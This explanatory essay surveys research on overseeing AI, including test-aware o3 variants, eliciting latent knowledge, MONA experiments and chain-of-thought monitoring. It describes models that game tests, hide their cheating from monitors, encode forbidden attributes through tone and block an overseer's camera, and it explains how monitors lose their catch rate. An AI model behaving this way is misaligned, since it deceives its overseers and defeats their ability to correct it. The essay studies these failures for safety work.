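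They studied versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. All the tasks involved programming, and the invented documents might have influenced the models in ways the researchers did not control. But the result shows that a good score can mislead. Testers who examined only the later model that expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. They could have repeated that test thousands of times without learning that the same model would break its promise in most cases if it held a different belief about the grader.

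## Deciding when evidence about the process is also needed

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software kept the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have produced more passing results.

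Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by fitting measuring equipment to some of the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They still judged the cars by results, but in conditions the software did not recognise as a test.

How well this works depends on how well testers can disguise a test. Suppose a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row and a 5% chance of passing 300. If it recognises 99.99%, testers need about 30,000 tests to reduce its chance of passing them all to 5%. If it recognises every test, it will always pass, so testers can't use its record to distinguish it from an honest system.

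Some situations are very hard to fake in a test. The chatbot in Biddulph's example would behave well until its overseers gave it the permissions it needed to take over a datacenter. Testers could give it fake permissions, but a capable model might notice. If they gave it real ones, the test could cause the takeover they wanted to prevent. In such cases, people need evidence about what goes on inside the system.

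### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many moving parts that its owner can't follow what the AI does with them, but the owner can watch the diamond through a camera.

The AI relies on a *predictor*, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. A powerful search might find a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing fake in its place, so that the predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but the search would then favour actions that fool all of them.

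The predictor can forecast the video correctly only if its calculation accounts for the theft. For example, if the thief puts a screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, the predictor has to forecast the rip. The owner could therefore learn the truth from a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer were "no", the owner could reject the plan without understanding it.

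Two very different reporters would do equally well in the obvious kind of training, which asks about cases so simple that people know the answers. Christiano and colleagues call them the *direct translator*, which finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and reports it, and the *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases.

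The report looks for better methods through a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation in which it would still go wrong. Some proposals try to obtain better training answers. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then reveal what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for all the tricks a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.

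Training a network to predict something may take much less computing than discovering an explanation that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, which could take much more computing to train. The first network might therefore still make better predictions than the best-informed people, even if AI assistants helped them learn more physics.

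Another proposal is to have a computer search for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and then have people adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people could use it to predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

In the remaining proposals, the two reporters still give the same answers on the training data, but training is designed to penalise the human simulator for how it works.

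| What training would penalise | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than modelling a person's beliefs | Translation from a very large predictor may be more complicated than the model of a person |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Imitating a person may be cheap in the cases used for training |
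| Use of the predictor's last calculations | The predictor may settle where the diamond is before it settles what the camera shows | If the thief has already fixed the camera, the owner's belief is settled before the theft |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation usually fits only one predictor | The simulator could check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense answers with any other |
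| Answers that conflict across similar cases | True answers fit together | The simulator could learn to pass the consistency checks |

These objections vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training cases would make the penalty on computing time work, and they call their objection to the consistency checks "very far from watertight". They also reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. That standard is sensible for a method that has to work with any future system, but the methods they reject, including the simple one, might still work in practice.

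Christiano put the chance that a method exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the report, held a contest for new ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but no proposal was a full solution.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Developers could also try to train systems that don't need such a reporter, by rewarding good steps as well as good results. This might help because judging only results can reward a bad method. For example, a pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong.

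In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a model's final answers with rewarding its reasoning steps on school word problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers and took less work from the people giving feedback. But getting correct steps required feedback on the steps, or a learned scorer that imitated such feedback. Compared with earlier work, the team's best method reduced wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and reduced faulty reasoning among solutions that reached the right answer from 14.0% to 3.4%.

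In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger advantage from judging individual steps on harder, competition-style problems. They trained a scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of steps. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. A scorer trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and choosing the most common answer was right for 69.6%.

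Developers nevertheless went on to train their reasoning models mainly on results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% as it was rewarded for correct final answers. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, but reported that steps are hard to judge, that they are hard to define outside mathematics, and that the model learned to exploit the scorer.

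The model trained this way often mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, accepting slightly lower performance to make the reasoning easier to read.

### Approving a step before seeing where it leads

Rewarding individual steps does not by itself stop a model from planning to exploit its scorer. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises *r* + *V*, where *r* is the reward for the action itself and *V* is the expected total of later rewards. If an early step makes the final score easier to game, *V* goes up and the model learns to take that step.

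*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing *V*. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action that maximises *r* + *A*, where *A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, and later results don't change it. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look promising to the overseer.

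Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover enough cases. With varied tests, the model gets a reward of 0.9 for the tests and 0.6 for the program, or 1.5. With trivial tests, it gets 0.9 and 1.0, or 1.9. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the model's reward for writing tests is 0.9 either way, so it gains nothing by making them trivial.

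Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They told the model to act as a bad programmer at first, so training had something to improve. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on better ones the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the programs scored lower during training but did better on the researchers' tests.

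In another experiment, the model had to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

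The ordinary model soon avoided the monitor's penalties, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model's score was about the best possible without using nationality.

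In the third test, a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected the first box. With ordinary training, the program blocked the camera with one box so that it could push in both. With MONA, it pushed in one and stopped. Versions in between gave each step credit for the rewards of the next few steps. Counting rewards from further ahead made the program better at the task when the overseer's estimates were poor, but also more likely to block the camera.

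The researchers designed these small experiments to bring out the problem, and the tasks with language models had only two steps. The experiments still show that the overseer must not look at results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of a summary with the score of a loan decision that a fixed model made from that summary. The model being trained learned to influence the fixed model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

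MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. A model can still flatter a user, or write a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues expect such tricks to be easier to detect, provided developers keep each step small enough to judge. MONA only removes the reward for learning longer tricks, so a model could still carry one out for some other reason.

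The drawback of MONA is that the model also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. The commentator Michael Redmond, who at first thought the move was a mistake, would presumably have rated it low as an overseer. AlphaGo's value network would have rated it higher, but that network learned from the results of games, so using it as the overseer would bring back much of what MONA removes.

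A MONA model can still surpass its overseer, because the overseer may recognise many good steps without being able to find them. But Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of their time, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and developers could catch most tricks by watching more closely.

### Reading what a model writes to itself

Closer monitoring of language models has mostly meant reading the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. This text became useful as evidence partly because developers were rewarding results. When training doesn't reward how the reasoning looks, a model is less likely to learn to make it look good.

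In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a reasoning model that had learned to game programming tasks. One of its tricks was to make the program exit before the tests could run. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught 95% of such cases when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw only the actions. The reasoning was often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

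Baker and colleagues then penalised the model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the model kept gaming the tasks and stopped writing about it, so the monitor caught hardly anything.

Google later found the same thing by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

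If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, cases of cheating rose from 100 at the start to about 126 by the end. Cases the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty removed many incriminating words without removing much of the cheating. This was a small run that produced no released model. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

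### What a monitor lets through

A monitor's value depends on how much cheating it catches, and that can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and cheats on 100 of them. A monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, and people discard everything it flags.

| | Monitor catches 80% of gaming | Monitor catches 20% of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed solutions flagged | 80 | 20 |
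| Honest solutions flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Gamed solutions passed | 20 | 80 |
| Honest solutions passed | 855 | 855 |
| Gaming among the passed solutions | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The better monitor removes most of the problem. The worse one hardly improves on the original 10%, although it still discards 45 honest solutions. It also produces 65 warnings instead of 125, and a manager who saw only that drop might think the model had become more honest.

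Google's figures show how a monitor could get worse in this way. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the gaming that the model mentions and none of the rest. When the model leaves 11.2% unmentioned, the monitor catches 80% overall, as in the middle column. When the unmentioned share rises to 36.4%, the monitor catches only 57%. If gaming also becomes 26% more common, about 6% of the solutions that pass are gamed, up from 2.3%.

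Developers can measure the catch rate by planting solutions they know to be gamed. But planted examples may be easier to catch than those a model produces after training has taught it not to reveal its gaming.

A monitor that reads only a model's reasoning is much more useful for detecting misconduct than for ruling it out. If a model writes that it plans to skip the tests, people have good reason to check what it did, but the absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that it ran them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put hints to the answers into questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

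Using a hint takes almost no work, though, so a model may not need to write about it. Getting round a complicated scorer is harder without writing out the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, rely on this point when they recommend reading the reasoning as one safeguard among several. They also warn that this safeguard may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

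### Will the reasoning stay readable?

A model can escape this kind of monitoring if it can do the work without writing it down, or if it can control what it writes. In March 2026 the second seemed unlikely, because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, even when asked to control it. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any model current in October. Google released it before the test existed, so nobody knew this at the time.

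By November, OpenAI expected monitoring to become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and after some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Both abilities are only indirect signs of how easy a model is to monitor, but they come from things developers do to make models more capable.

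OpenAI's Astra had already started an argument about this. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says that Astra is reportedly a *looped transformer*, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times so that it can do more work before writing each word.

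When a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, developers may be able to reverse some of that change. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when reading its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. They don't use a monitor in this training, so the model doesn't learn to avoid one. The method helped with three test models that had become harder to monitor, including one that earlier training had taught to evade a monitor.

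This is encouraging, but a model's written reasoning can let a reader predict its answer without revealing what is wrong with it. If a model writes "return 7 for this input", the reader can predict exactly what its program will do, but still has to know that the program should calculate the 7 instead of hard-coding it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some systems don't write out any reasoning. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, and its networks output only numbers. Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't yet have. They published their first results in 2023.

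When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces a long list of internal numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished good play from slightly worse play.

1. They chose positions in which AlphaZero's search had found a good continuation and also a weaker one.
2. They looked for a set of weights that gave the network's internal numbers a higher total along the good continuation than along the weaker one. They preferred sets in which most of the weights were zero. Each such set was a candidate for a chess concept.
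3. They collected other positions in which the candidate was prominent, and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them. If it then chose better moves in the rest, the candidate was something a student could learn. Most candidates failed.
4. They compared the surviving candidates with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's own games, and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

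Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, without any explanation in words, and then tried positions they had not seen before. All four did better on these new positions than on the first set.

Biddulph's *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* recommends this kind of test for explanations of what an AI does. People can't easily check whether an explanation matches the AI's real reasons, but they can check whether it helps someone solve new problems. By that standard, the grandmasters had learned something, though they may not have learned why the moves work, since they were given only examples.

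The study was also very small and had no comparison group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from the players realising that the positions called for unusual moves. A fairer test would give other grandmasters the same amount of time with good positions that don't illustrate the concepts.

The method is also much better suited to teaching than to catching a dangerous system. Schut and colleagues kept only the ideas that a student could learn, which makes sense for a chess lesson, but an inspector would worry most about the ideas they discarded. The researchers could also rely on AlphaZero's moves being good, because chess has a clear winner. Someone who used the method on a system that games its scorer might extract the trick and teach it to people as an insight.

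### What it costs to insist on understanding

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who ran the research nonprofit Ought, argued in 2022 that people should build AI systems out of steps they can understand, and supervise those steps instead of the results. They gave the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, whose engineers could not launch thousands of telescopes and keep the design that worked. But the engineers had good reason to expect success because they understood the parts and how they fitted together.

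Stuhlmüller and Byun also argued that results can't help with some of the questions people most want answered. Nobody can train a system on the effects of a policy over the next fifty years, because the results will come too late. A system that people can supervise step by step could still give useful advice. Ought was building its research assistant, Elicit, to work this way.

The history of AI provides the strongest evidence against them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods relying on search and learning had repeatedly overtaken those that build in human knowledge, including in chess and Go. If this continues, a developer who accepts only steps that people understand will fall behind one who doesn't. Stuhlmüller and Byun recognised this danger, but hoped that systems built from understandable steps could be made competitive.

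Christiano and colleagues worry about the same competition. They accept that people could avoid the vault problem by not building systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but somebody may build such systems anyway if they work very well. A good reporter would let people keep the powerful search and ask only whether the diamond is safe, which requires much less than understanding the whole plan. So far, nobody knows how to ensure that the reporter answers honestly.

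The value of understanding a strategy depends on how much a hidden failure would cost. Suppose an opaque strategy earns $5 more per use than one that people understand. If a failure costs $100, the opaque strategy is worth using as long as it fails less than once in 20 uses, and about 60 trials without a failure support that. If a failure costs $5 million, it has to fail less than once in a million uses, which takes about three million trials without a failure to support. Even three million aren't enough if the system can recognise a trial, because it could behave differently in actual use.

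Stuhlmüller and Byun's approach, which relies on steps that an overseer can judge, would sacrifice a lot of performance in Go for almost no benefit, because a failure only means losing a game. Giving up some performance for such steps seems worthwhile when a system runs a power grid or has broad access to a company's computers, at least until someone has a reliable way to find out what the system is hiding.

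The sacrifice doesn't have to be permanent, because an overseer can learn. Developers can let a system search freely in a game or a simulation, where failures do little harm, and then study what it finds. Redmond had no reason to approve of move 37, a fifth-line shoulder hit, in 2016, but a professional who has spent years studying KataGo's games might well approve such a move today before seeing where it leads.
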